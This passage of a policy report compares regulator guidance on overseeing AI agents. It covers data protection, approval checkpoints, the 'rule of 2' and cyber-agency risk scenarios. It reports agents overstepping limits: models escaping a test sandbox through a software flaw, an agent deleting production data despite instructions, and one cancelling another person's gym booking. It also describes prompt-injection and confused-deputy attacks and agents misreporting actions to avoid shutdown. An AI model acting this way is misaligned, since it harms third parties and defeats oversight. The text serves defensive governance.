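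The reliance on cases supplied by companies is a more serious weakness. Apart from the OpenClaw study and those involving government agencies, the case studies describe companies' own products or internal systems, and IMDA thanks every featured company as a contributor. The acknowledgements include no trade union or consumer association. None of the cases reports an override rate, although IMDA recommends measuring it. IMDA asks for further examples of "responsible deployment" that demonstrate one of the four dimensions, so a company whose approval process had failed would have little reason to respond.

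IMDA presents the cases as practical examples, not independent evaluations. It calls the framework a living document and invites feedback on whether the four dimensions work in practice. The trials with Google show that IMDA will publish unflattering results. When the framework first appeared, MDDI said IMDA was developing separate guidelines for testing agents, which could give companies a more consistent way to report how their controls perform.

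## The UK and Spanish data-protection authorities on AI agents

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but data-protection law already applies to most organisations in the EU and the UK whose agents handle personal data. The UK's ICO and its Spanish counterpart have published their views on how that law applies when software plans and acts by itself.

Most duties under data-protection law fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. If the online shop rents its refund agent from a software company, the shop is normally the controller and the software company its processor.

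### The ICO report of January 2026

The ICO published its Tech Futures report on agentic AI on 8 January 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *ICO tech futures report agentic AI*, 2026). The ICO presents the report as early thinking rather than guidance, but the UK legal duties it describes are binding.

In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO says developers and deployers cannot blame an agent for how it uses personal data. It accepts that they do not fully control what an agent does, but holds them responsible because they choose whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. It expects that no agent will be conscious or have intentions within the next two to five years, and says nobody should treat agents as legal entities. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying in October that "autonomy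 is not an excuse for poor compliance".

An agent can depend on a model, tools and other agents from several suppliers, which may make it harder to establish which organisation is responsible. The new risks listed by the ICO include the difficulty of telling controllers from processors along this supply chain.

One of the ICO's main findings is that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. Suppose two shops give their refund agents the same instructions, but one agent can open only the disputed order while the other can search the whole customer database and every employee's email. The second shop will struggle to comply with data minimisation, the duty to use only the personal data needed for a purpose. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later, and compares this to the security principle of least privilege.

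The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit an agent's access to data. Some thought people might start with narrow permissions and widen them as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred to give an agent plenty of context from the start, because it then performs better and personalises its results. The ICO acknowledges that agents need data to be useful, but still requires a justifiable reason for each use of that data.

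Design also affects whether people can exercise their rights. The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent uses incorrect information to judge how reliable a prospective tenant would be. If the agent uses only sources the company has approved, someone can probably find the error. A future agent might collect information from a vast number of data sets and draw its own inferences, which would make the applicant's right to have the error corrected much harder to exercise.

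The ICO doubts that ordinary users can govern agents themselves. Many current agents let users set limits, such as a sum above which the agent must ask before buying, and some let users watch as the agent works through a browser. But members of the public are unlikely to know how to apply or update a full set of safeguards, or how to fix a problem when an agent's actions are too fast or complicated to follow. The ICO therefore expects suppliers to put good governance in place before they sell an agent, and to ensure that it suits the customer and the task.

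The ICO considers it unclear whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests that they may come to rely on supervisor agents. A supervisor agent could read other agents' logs, interpret them and intervene when necessary. In a company with fifty agents, for example, it might pause one that had opened records unrelated to its task.

Supervisor agents would reduce the amount of work people have to check, but someone would still have to check the supervisor, and the ICO does not explain how. The ICO notes that splitting a job among several specialised agents can improve accuracy but make it harder to see what data the system uses and where it makes decisions. Adding a supervisor agent could make this harder still.

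For organisations that let agents make decisions about people, the ICO lists four things to consider:

- how the decisions affect people
- how to tell those people clearly that the organisation uses automation
- how to let them contest a decision
- how to let humans intervene effectively and meaningfully

The fourth will probably be the hardest. The ICO warns that because agents take many actions and decisions to reach a goal, people could have less opportunity to step in and correct them. It also warns of "cascading hallucinations", invented facts that spread to databases and other agents, like the false inventory figure in IMDA's example.

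In *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, the ICO sets out four scenarios for the next two to five years, based on how capable agents become and how widely people use them. If agents remain weak and rare, people supervise them heavily and use them mostly for low-risk tasks. If weak agents become ubiquitous, they need frequent checkpoints, which are expensive and which irresponsible or ill-informed users may skip. If agents become capable but remain rare, most harm comes from misuse rather than error. If capable agents become ubiquitous, harm can come from agents working exactly as intended, and mistakes are hard to spot among so much activity. Approval checkpoints would help most in the second scenario and less in the fourth, where users may approve an invasive search because they wanted it.

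### What has become of the promised guidance

In January, the ICO promised to clarify its expectations of agents through a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, with an interim update on automated decisions. It then consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO describes the UK's replacement for Article 22 as "a right of challenge with safeguards". When agents are involved, a challenge may come late. For example, a lettings company's AI agent may have offered a flat to someone else and closed the file by the time a rejected applicant complains.

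The draft is non-binding, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Reed Smith also reports that when the ICO examined recruitment, it found that many organisations claimed to include human review, but the review was often inconsistent or superficial. Human review would take their process outside the restrictions on automated decisions. In practice, software was making decisions without applicants knowing. An organisation could misdescribe an agent's decisions in the same way.

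The code now has a firmer legal basis than in January. The government was still preparing the necessary legislation in the spring, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update March 2026*. Regulations (SI 2026/425) have since given the ICO a duty to produce the code, according to *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The ICO's *Next steps* says the code will have "implications for agentic AI".

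None of this work was complete by mid-November. The ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its 13 November report on language models and agents in online advertising. It is also planning separate guidance on agentic AI, which it told the government on 29 May it would work on during 2026/27. Local Government Lawyer reports that this guidance will explain how to make agentic systems comply with the UK GDPR.

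To prepare for the code, the ICO ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The 37-page document sets out the ICO's current expectations on six themes and asks how organisations meet them, as Rijo reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The document is not binding, but the answers will inform the code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. Rijo counts the requests under each theme and picks out the most specific in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026).

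| Theme | Requests | What the ICO wants to know, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | How organisations record an agent's identity alongside its actions, in logs that reveal tampering |
| Transparency | 8 | How summaries and audit trails show what an agent did and with whose data |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers so that everyone knows who is controller and who is processor |
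| Automated decision-making | 5 | How logging supports lawful decisions that have several stages |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | How organisations have judged whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How organisations justify using personal data to train the models that coordinate other agents |

The question about multi-stage decisions is central to human oversight, and the ICO is still collecting evidence on it. The ICO also concedes that many of the problems need technical and organisational solutions as well as policy.

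### The Spanish guide

Spain's data-protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), covers oversight in much more detail. Its 71-page guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), is for organisations that use agents to process personal data. It excludes private household use and the development of language models, and the AEPD calls it an introductory study. The GDPR duties it explains are binding, but most of the measures it lists are options for controllers to choose from. The AEPD warns against adding safeguards without evidence that each serves a purpose, which it calls "checkbox security" or "security theatre".

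The AEPD suggests starting with the task rather than the technology. In its example, an agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks exchange rates, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. The basic legal analysis would be the same if an office assistant or a travel agency did this work with the same data. The controller should then examine what the agent changes. For instance, the agent may contact more outside services or keep the employee's travel history in its memory.

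Like IMDA, AEPD warns that agents can behave differently from one run to the next and that their errors can build up. Even a delayed response from another service can change an agent's whole plan. AEPD attributes this unpredictability to poor control of the system rather than to agents themselves, though it accepts that control becomes harder as systems grow more complex.

For these reasons, AEPD says a controller who adds an agent to an existing process must carry out a new round of risk management. The controller may also need a data protection impact assessment, the formal study that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data, depending on what the process does and the kind of agent.

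### Article 22 and a chain of actions

AEPD stresses that automating a task with an agent does not always produce an automated decision under Article 22. It gives the example of an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests. This use falls outside the article because none of the agent's many choices has a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

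AEPD relies on European guidelines from 2017 to judge whether an effect is significant. A decision may qualify if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, in the most extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against people. If it qualifies, the controller must check that one of the exceptions applies, provide the safeguards, and give the person meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences.

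These criteria are harder to apply to a sequence of actions. Suppose the lettings company's agent reads an application, orders a credit report, estimates the applicant's income from bank statements, calculates a score and sends a refusal. The refusal is the step most likely to have a significant effect, but the income estimate may have determined the refusal. If an employee approves the refusal after seeing only the score, a human has taken part only in the last step.

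AEPD has no rule for whether to treat such a sequence as one decision or several. It tells controllers to consider whether an agent's actions are automated decisions under Article 22, and to inform people if using an agent leads to additional ones. It also suggests automatic checks on an agent's partial decisions at points where errors could build up. AEPD says that an effective human review requires information about how the system collected its input data and what relevant context it left out. By that standard, an employee who saw only the score did not have enough information to supervise the refusal.

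An agent may also make a decision that nobody intended. The AEPD lists breaches of Article 22 among the possible consequences of failing to control an agent's reasoning. If a company asks its agent only to gather documents, but the agent also discards applications it considers weak, the agent has excluded people without any human review. To discover this, the company would have to examine what the agent did, because the written instructions would not show it.

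AEPD also says that "other automated actions" carry risks even though Article 22 does not cover them. For example, if the agent emails one applicant's bank statements to another, it discloses confidential data without making a significant decision about either person. An agent might also consent to something or sign a contract on a user's behalf while trying to access an online service. AEPD wants controllers to manage these risks under their general duty to protect people's rights, and in particular to plan from the start how to reverse certain actions.

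This extension is important because much of the harm an agent can do comes from ordinary actions such as sending, deleting or changing something. The drawback is that controllers have more discretion, because the duty to manage risk does not specify when a human must be involved.

### The "rule of 2"

AEPD offers a simple test to identify agents that are too dangerous to run unsupervised. The "rule of 2" began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and several authors, including the technology company Meta, have since adapted it to agents. In AEPD's version, an agent must not combine all three of these features without human supervision or another safeguard:

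1. It processes information that the organisation does not control, such as incoming email.
2. It has access to sensitive information.
3. It acts automatically, for example by sending a message or changing a record.

The danger comes from combining untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act. A prompt injection in an email could lead the agent to find private data and send it out. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically, has unrestricted access to sensitive files and accepts messages with no protection against attack. It says nobody should allow that configuration.

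An agent with only two of the features may be manageable under certain conditions. If it reads uncontrolled information and can access sensitive data, a person must supervise any automatic action. If it reads uncontrolled information and acts automatically, it must have no access to sensitive or personal data. If it can access sensitive data and acts automatically, the organisation must guarantee the integrity and security of the information the agent uses.

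The shop's refund agent has all three features, because it reads customers' messages, opens their records and makes payments. The shop could have an employee approve each payment. It could also split the job between two programs. One would read the message and pass on only an order number and a fixed complaint code, and the other would open the record and pay without seeing the customer's text. The split would limit what an attacker could do, and employees would not have to check every refund.

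The AEPD describes the rule as a cybersecurity minimum and a starting point for analysis. The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes when it uses trustworthy data, or address whether the data is accurate, unbiased or necessary. An organisation that relies on human supervision to satisfy the rule also depends on how carefully the supervisor works.

### Supervisors who trust too much or take the blame

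AEPD lists human supervision as a threat because a controller may design a process with a supervisor but implement the supervision badly. The supervisor may lack training, motivation or the resources to interpret results, or the system may be opaque. Automation bias makes this worse, and AEPD says it grows as people trust the system more and have less information about it.

Agents can encourage that trust. AEPD describes an "illusion of reliability", in which a system appears consistent and effective although nobody has solid evidence that its results are valid. It also warns of feedback loops, in which an agent stores its own output in long-term memory and reuses it later, reinforcing an early mistake. The loop can also influence the supervisor. In the lettings company, an employee who sees the agent give similar applicants low scores month after month may come to see the pattern as normal.

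The second threat AEPD identifies is shifting all responsibility to the user or the human supervisor. When something goes wrong, an organisation may be tempted to blame the person who approved the action and ignore the wider problems that made the incident possible. For example, an employee who has to approve 300 refusals a day might not notice that one is based on another applicant's credit report. The company could discipline the employee, but it set the workload and chose the agent that mixed up the files.

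The AEPD accepts that supervisors should have clearly assigned responsibility, but says their role cannot replace the controller's duty to design the process carefully and choose a suitable agent. Its guide goes further here than the ICO's report, which concentrates on organisations blaming the software. An approval checkpoint could make it easier to blame an employee, because it records who approved the action.

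### AEPD's oversight measures

The AEPD's recommended measures for keeping agents under control overlap considerably with Singapore's framework, which the AEPD cites and which IMDA had published only weeks earlier. The four levels of autonomy are nearly identical, and both texts use a delivery route twice as long as the median as an example of an action that needs approval. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two regulators reached the same conclusion independently.

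**Degree of autonomy.** The controller must decide how much autonomy an agent has in each process, and must justify and document the choice with evidence. AEPD suggests adjustable controls, ranging from letting the agent run unattended where impact and risk are low to requiring people to intervene in detail where they are high. The lettings company's agent might arrange viewings by itself but need an employee's approval for each step of a tenancy assessment.

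People can also limit an agent's autonomy over its plan. In AEPD's example, a law firm fixes the stages of a court case in advance and lets agents work out the details of each stage. The agents cannot skip a stage or borrow one from another country's procedure, a mistake AEPD warns about. Like IMDA, AEPD recommends introducing agents gradually. It also mentions an observation mode, in which the agent watches how people work before it adapts its responses.

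**Checkpoints.** The controller defines in advance which actions, particularly sensitive ones, need human approval. The AEPD lists the same four kinds of action as IMDA and adds the use of a person's login details from the agent's memory for a critical task. If the lettings company's agent has stored an employee's password for a credit bureau, it would need approval before using the password to order a report, because permission for one task could otherwise extend to many others.

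AEPD also proposes mandatory supervision for particular tools. The agent might search listings freely, while a system-level limit keeps the tool that sends refusals locked until an employee approves. For mass transfers of data or disclosures to third parties, AEPD suggests requiring the user to take an explicit action.

**Reversibility.** AEPD asks controllers to assess whether they need a way to undo certain actions, such as changes to personal data. If the agent overwrites an applicant's employment details, the company should be able to restore the earlier version. AEPD covers this measure in one sentence and does not explain how to choose which actions it should apply to. For actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing bank statements to a stranger, the company would need a checkpoint instead.

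**Effective human supervision.** AEPD's most demanding measure concerns the person who reviews an agent's decisions. It sets out five things to evaluate:

- **Competence and authority.** The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome. A junior employee who can only add a comment to a refusal does not.
- **Preparation and training.** The reviewer must be able to judge the decision in context and know the system's limitations, such as a tendency to misread irregular income.
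- **Independence.** The organisation should look for pressure that might stop the reviewer from disagreeing. A target of 300 approvals a day would be one example.
- **Diligence.** The reviewer must actually do the work, and the organisation should check in particular for automation bias.
- **Means.** The reviewer needs a way to intervene at the right moment, the necessary information and tools, and enough time for each decision.

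The information requirement covers the applicant's data, how the system collected it, relevant facts that the system ignored, and the system's capabilities and limits. The reviewer may also need data that the agent never considered. For example, a lettings employee might need to know that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. Few people could study all this in the thirty seconds that a quick approval might take, so a company that applied AEPD's criteria seriously would have to send its reviewers fewer cases.

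AEPD's guide also suggests hiding some personal details from the person who signs a decision, to reduce bias. For example, an employee could assess a tenancy application without seeing the applicant's name. This may conflict with the reviewer's need for full information, and the controller would have to decide which details matter. AEPD also recommends regular audits of whether human supervision works, but it does not specify a measure such as the override rate.

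**Escalation paths.** AEPD proposes real-time monitoring that transfers control to a person when it detects high risk, uncertainty or unusual behaviour. AEPD adds one trigger to those IMDA suggests: access to sensitive categories of data that the task does not require. If the lettings company's agent began reading medical letters in an applicant's file, the monitoring software would alert an employee, who would take over the case.

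The person does not have to watch the agent continuously, but must be available when the alert arrives and able to understand the situation quickly. The AEPD allows agents to monitor other agents for this purpose. It argues that an organisation that automates its operations must automate their supervision at least as much. That supports the ICO's expectation about supervisor agents, but the AEPD gives them the more limited role of bringing problems to a person's attention.

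AEPD suggests applying the **four-eyes principle**, in which two people verify the result, to automated processes that greatly affect people's rights and freedoms. For example, two employees might separately review an agent's recommendation to end a tenancy. AEPD expects this to add a layer of trust and keep reviewers critical. The second employee may simply agree if they can see that a colleague has already approved, so it would be better to record both judgements before either person sees the other's. AEPD leaves that detail to the controller. It also makes the measure optional, whereas the AI Act will require double verification for certain biometric matches.

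**Circuit breakers and hard step limits.** A circuit breaker is software that automatically stops an agent when it detects a predefined problem. The AEPD's examples include an infinite loop, a departure from the agent's goal, mass access to data, and an attempt to exchange data in bulk. Circuit breakers are useful against fast failures that a person would notice too late. For example, if an agent that normally opens one applicant's file suddenly opens 500, the circuit breaker stops it without waiting for an employee.

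AEPD mentions hard step limits in the heading for this measure but does not explain them. The term usually means a fixed maximum number of actions in one run. A thirty-step limit would stop an agent that kept ordering the same credit report, even if no monitor had recognised the loop. The limit may also interrupt legitimate work, and stopping halfway can leave records inconsistent, so the organisation needs a plan for what happens next. AEPD recommends contingency plans that specify who must do what when an agent fails.

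### Oversight records are personal data too

Most of these measures depend on records. A reviewer cannot assess a refusal without knowing which sources the agent used, and an applicant cannot effectively contest a refusal that nobody can reconstruct. AEPD recommends keeping the data that went into a decision, the intermediate data and the system's settings, including those that control randomness. The organisation can then rerun the case and compare the results. AEPD also suggests regularly testing the system on a fixed set of cases with known correct results, to detect changes after an update.

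Detailed logs create their own risks because they may contain personal data about applicants, people mentioned in their files and the employees who use the agent. AEPD warns that logging can become "hyper-surveillance" of those employees. If several departments share a language model, its logs could also combine information about one person from processes that should remain separate.

AEPD proposes separate logs for the shared language model and for each process. The model's log would hold only minimal details of each request, not its content. Each process's log would hold the content that process needs, with a fixed retention period and, where possible, codes in place of users' names. The lettings company could then reconstruct a refusal without leaving the applicant's bank statements in a log shared across the organisation. IMDA also recommends logging, but from a data-protection perspective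 a company must justify the records it keeps for oversight as well as the data its agent uses.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has discussed agentic AI in a podcast. According to *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, the podcast warns that agents could worsen the known risks of generative AI. Errors might pass through several decisions before anyone spots them, and a system trained on biased data might do more damage. The podcast has no legal force, and its concerns largely match those of the ICO and AEPD.

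## The joint security guidance of six cyber agencies

Data-protection authorities are mainly concerned with what an agent does with people's information, while cyber security agencies worry more about what an attacker could make it do and the damage it could cause even without an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sets out the shared advice of six cyber security agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May 2026.

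The guidance creates no legal duties. According to a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), it is the first cyber security guidance on agentic AI from the "Five Eyes", the alliance of these five countries. It is intended for readers in government, industry and critical infrastructure, and has separate chapters for the developers who build agents, the vendors who sell them and the operators who run them. Organisations that buy agents can use the chapters for developers to decide what to look for in a product.

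According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the guidance's central message is that agents do not need an entirely new security discipline. Agents run on ordinary computers and networks, so the agencies want organisations to manage them within existing security programmes. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider whether a task needs an agent.

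### Five classes of risk

The agencies divide the risks into five classes and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Class | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, and an attacker who controls it gains that access | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts |
| Design and configuration | The system includes unsafe components, outdated permissions or weak barriers between agents | An attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds |
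| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs security updates also deletes firewall logs at an insider's request |
| Structure | Errors and attacks spread through connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks, overload the system and accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component or design choice caused an action | Several agents together mishandle a payment or a record and leave fragmented logs |

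In the customer-support scenario, the organisation checks permissions only when the system starts. The agent keeps relying on that approval after the attacker takes over the scheduling component, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time.

In the behaviour scenario, a malicious insider asks the agent to install an update on every device and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not part of the privileged IT group, but the agent can write to the whole file system and does both jobs, so no technical break-in is needed. The company may have lost the records it needs to investigate.

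Agents can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. The agencies warn of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running for as long as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart.

### How an attacker could misuse a procurement agent

The procurement scenario shows how convenient decisions can make a trusted agent dangerous. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions after launch. Other agents gradually come to depend on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.

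The attacker can commit fraud by compromising a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses, without breaking into the financial system. For example, a tool that looks up exchange rates could return a rate along with an instruction to change a supplier's bank details and approve an invoice. The agent has permission to do both, so these actions trigger no alert. In the audit logs, they look like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays discovery of the fraud.

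This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Several of the agencies' recommendations could interrupt it. Under least privilege, an agent that only needs to read contracts could not change them. If the system checked permissions before every action, it could refuse the change of bank details. The organisation could also use separate agents for reading and acting, with strict limits on what passes between them. Requiring human approval before payment would let an employee phone the supplier to check.

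The agencies also recommend giving every agent its own cryptographically secured identity and refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted register. This would stop an impostor but not the procurement attack, because the payment request comes from the genuine agent. They recommend comprehensive logs of what agents do, which tools they use and how they communicate, stored where the agents cannot alter them.

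### Oversight from design to operation

The agencies ask developers to design agents with human control points throughout their work. People should be able to monitor an agent live and interrupt it, and the agent should wait for human approval at decision-making steps. After the task, people should be able to audit the work and reverse it. In the procurement case, an employee might stop a faulty comparison of suppliers, approve the final choice, and later cancel a mistaken order.

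Developers should also set explicit boundaries on an agent's planning, so that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work on its own. For example, an agent that collects price quotes should not be able to sign a contract just because signing seems like the natural next step.

The agencies recommend testing an agent during development at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. An agent that drafts sensible purchase orders for an employee may behave less well when it can send them itself. The agencies also recommend that developers keep earlier versions of the system so that they can restore one in which the agent behaved well. Restoring an earlier version repairs the agent but does not undo its actions, such as a payment it has already sent to a fraudster.

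The agencies recommend deploying an agent in phases, gradually giving it more access and autonomy. The procurement agent might begin by drafting orders, then place small orders with existing suppliers, and only later deal with new ones. The organisation should evaluate the agent continuously, use the results to inform each expansion, and reduce the agent's autonomy again if it fails. The agencies do not say how long a phase should last or what error rate would justify the next one.

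They also recommend a fail-safe default: when uncertain, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer. For example, if an invoice matches no purchase order, the agent should leave it unpaid and ask the reviewer. This works only if something detects the uncertainty, and the agencies warn that language models often produce plausible answers when they lack the necessary knowledge. A separate program that compares invoices with orders would be a more dependable trigger than the agent's own assessment of its uncertainty.

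Once an agent is in operation, the agencies want operators to classify its actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Operators should require approval for actions where an error would do serious damage, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They should also quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the insider in the patching scenario.

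One incident supports putting the checkpoint before the action. Crowell & Moring describe a technology company whose agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, despite instructions not to run destructive commands. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports what appears to be the same incident, at the start-up PocketOS, and says the agent wiped the database in nine seconds. A person monitoring the agent live would have had almost no chance to stop it.

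The agencies pay much less attention to the people who give approval. They do not discuss automation bias or how many requests a reviewer can handle, which are both central to IMDA's framework. They recommend reviewing high-risk incidents in which a person refused an agent's action. In their guidance, these refusals help reveal problems with the agent or its limits, while IMDA uses refusals mainly to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

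### Who decides when an agent needs approval

The agencies say that system designers or operators must decide when human approval is necessary and should not delegate that decision to the agent. In the procurement case, for example, an agent that mistakes a fraudulent invoice for a routine one will probably also conclude that nobody needs to approve it. An attacker who can influence the agent could also tell it that the finance director has already approved the payment.

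The safest way to apply the rule is a system-level limit. The payment system could hold every payment that is above £10,000 or goes to a new bank account until an employee approves it.

Writing a policy in advance may not be enough. At Dayos, the company in IMDA's case study, the agent can still bypass the engineers by miscategorizing an IT ticket. If the agencies' rule were applied strictly, the need for approval would depend on the action itself, such as changing a database connection, regardless of how the agent classified the ticket.

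An agent that follows the advice to stop and escalate when uncertain is choosing to involve a human. This is compatible with the rule if the agent can ask for more supervision than its designers require but never for less. An unnecessary request takes some of a reviewer's time, which could become a problem if the agent asks too often.

### Approval by agents and by people

The agencies recommend that multiple agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human approve high-stakes actions in addition to the agents.

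Suppose the procurement agent wants to renew a contract for office supplies. One agent could check the budget and another the terms, and the renewal would go ahead if both agreed. For a large payment to a new supplier, the same agents would check the proposal first and a finance manager would then decide. The manager would not spend time on proposals the agents had rejected. However, a manager who knows several agents have agreed may examine the payment less carefully.

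The agencies do not define moderate or high stakes, and they do not say how many agents must agree or whether those agents should use different models and sources. These details matter because the agents in the procurement scenario trust one another implicitly. If the checking agents accept the procurement agent's account of an invoice, their approval adds nothing. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, argues that approval by several parties depends on reviewers having different context and making relatively uncorrelated errors, which it says is not safe to assume when agents replace people.

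For moderate-stakes actions, this rule is less cautious than the practice at Dayos, where an engineer must approve them. It is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' design-stage advice, which is to require human approval of "decision-making steps", without mentioning stakes. They advise operators to require human approval of high-impact actions, which fits the rule better and is more practical for an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a day.

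### Agents that misreport their actions or resist being stopped

Human approval also depends on accurate information about what an agent is doing. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained, or conceal a security flaw it has found.

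The agencies describe this as behaviour that people would interpret as deceptive, so the warning applies whether or not an agent can intend to deceive. They cite no particular experiments or incidents as evidence. In practice, the warning means that reviewers should not rely only on an agent's own report. If the procurement agent reports a payment of £5,000 to a known supplier, for example, the organisation should be able to check the amount and the account in the bank's records.

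To make such checks possible, the agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. Monitoring software should flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. Agents should be unable to change their own privileges, and organisations should regularly test whether an agent can get around its monitors, its limits or human approval.

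The agencies give less detail about how to stop an agent that resists. They recommend constraints that agents cannot override and the ability to interrupt a task. Unlike IMDA in its guidance on OpenClaw, they do not specify that the stop mechanism should run on infrastructure the agent cannot reach.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued further interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, after several incidents involving unsanctioned activity by AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. The measures the NCSC asks for include an emergency shutdown capability so that organisations can rapidly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC* report.

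### The Australian note of July 2026

One of the incidents that summer happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks. According to a 24 July note by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, left their testing environment to find the solutions to the test. They got out partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then connected to the internet and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data.

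ASD stresses that OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test did not reflect ordinary use. The test still exposed a weakness in relying on isolation alone. The joint guidance recommends sandboxes for testing agents and barriers between agents in live use, but these also depend on software that may contain flaws. ASD repeats its advice to use overlapping layers of security.

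Despite the incident, ASD's note encourages organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence. ASD expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, who could use them to respond more effectively to sophisticated attacks. But agents doing this work may need access to sensitive systems, so ASD advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and grant more autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve. It also asks for clear approval points for higher-risk activities, and for records that let people review and, where necessary, reverse what an agent has done.

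### Are agents only for low-risk tasks?

The July advice is easier to follow than the joint guidance on which tasks to give agents. In the joint guidance's introduction, the six agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but much of the rest explains how to control agents that take high-impact actions. An organisation that followed the introduction would seem to have little need for those controls.

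Taken literally, the sentence would rule out many agents that companies already use, such as refund agents, which handle customers' personal data and send money. The procurement agent in the scenario also approves payments and has access to contracts. Yet the agencies blame the outcome on excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls, and do not say that the organisation should have kept agents out of procurement.

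Readers have interpreted the advice differently. ITPro summarises it as advice to use agents only where strictly necessary. MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption* says organisations can start with low-risk work and then expand to more critical applications. *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), from the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the restriction but also describes a gradual expansion as security controls mature.

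The agencies' own statements mostly favour gradual expansion. In their conclusion, they advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and their recommendations on phased rollout would make little sense if agents could never move beyond such tasks. CISA's announcement omits the restriction and emphasises limits on access. In a blog post republished by New Business, the UK's NCSC encourages "scalable adoption" and tells organisations to start small. According to DIGIT, the NCSC says an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

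The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition issued in July and modified in September, provides some evidence for the stricter reading. It rewords the sentence before the restriction but keeps the restriction itself, although the agency had an opportunity to soften it.

The guidance is best read as advising organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expand only when they have evidence that their controls work. On this reading, the rules for high-impact actions prepare an organisation for more demanding work and also contain an agent whose low-risk task unexpectedly leads to a dangerous action. For example, installing updates is routine, but the agent in the patching scenario could also delete the firewall logs.

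On this reading, organisations still have no test for when to expand a rollout. The agencies' phased approach depends on evaluation, but they say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. For now, an organisation that gives an agent sensitive work has to rely partly on its own judgement. The agencies advise it to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

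### The gym booking of August 2026

A gym booking soon showed how a low-risk task could go wrong. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a man identified as Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw to book him into a gym class. The assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude model, found a flaw in the gym's software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the system was supposed to allow.

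Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's reservation. It then removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third place. It told him what it had done, but when he asked it to put the other person back, it said it could not.

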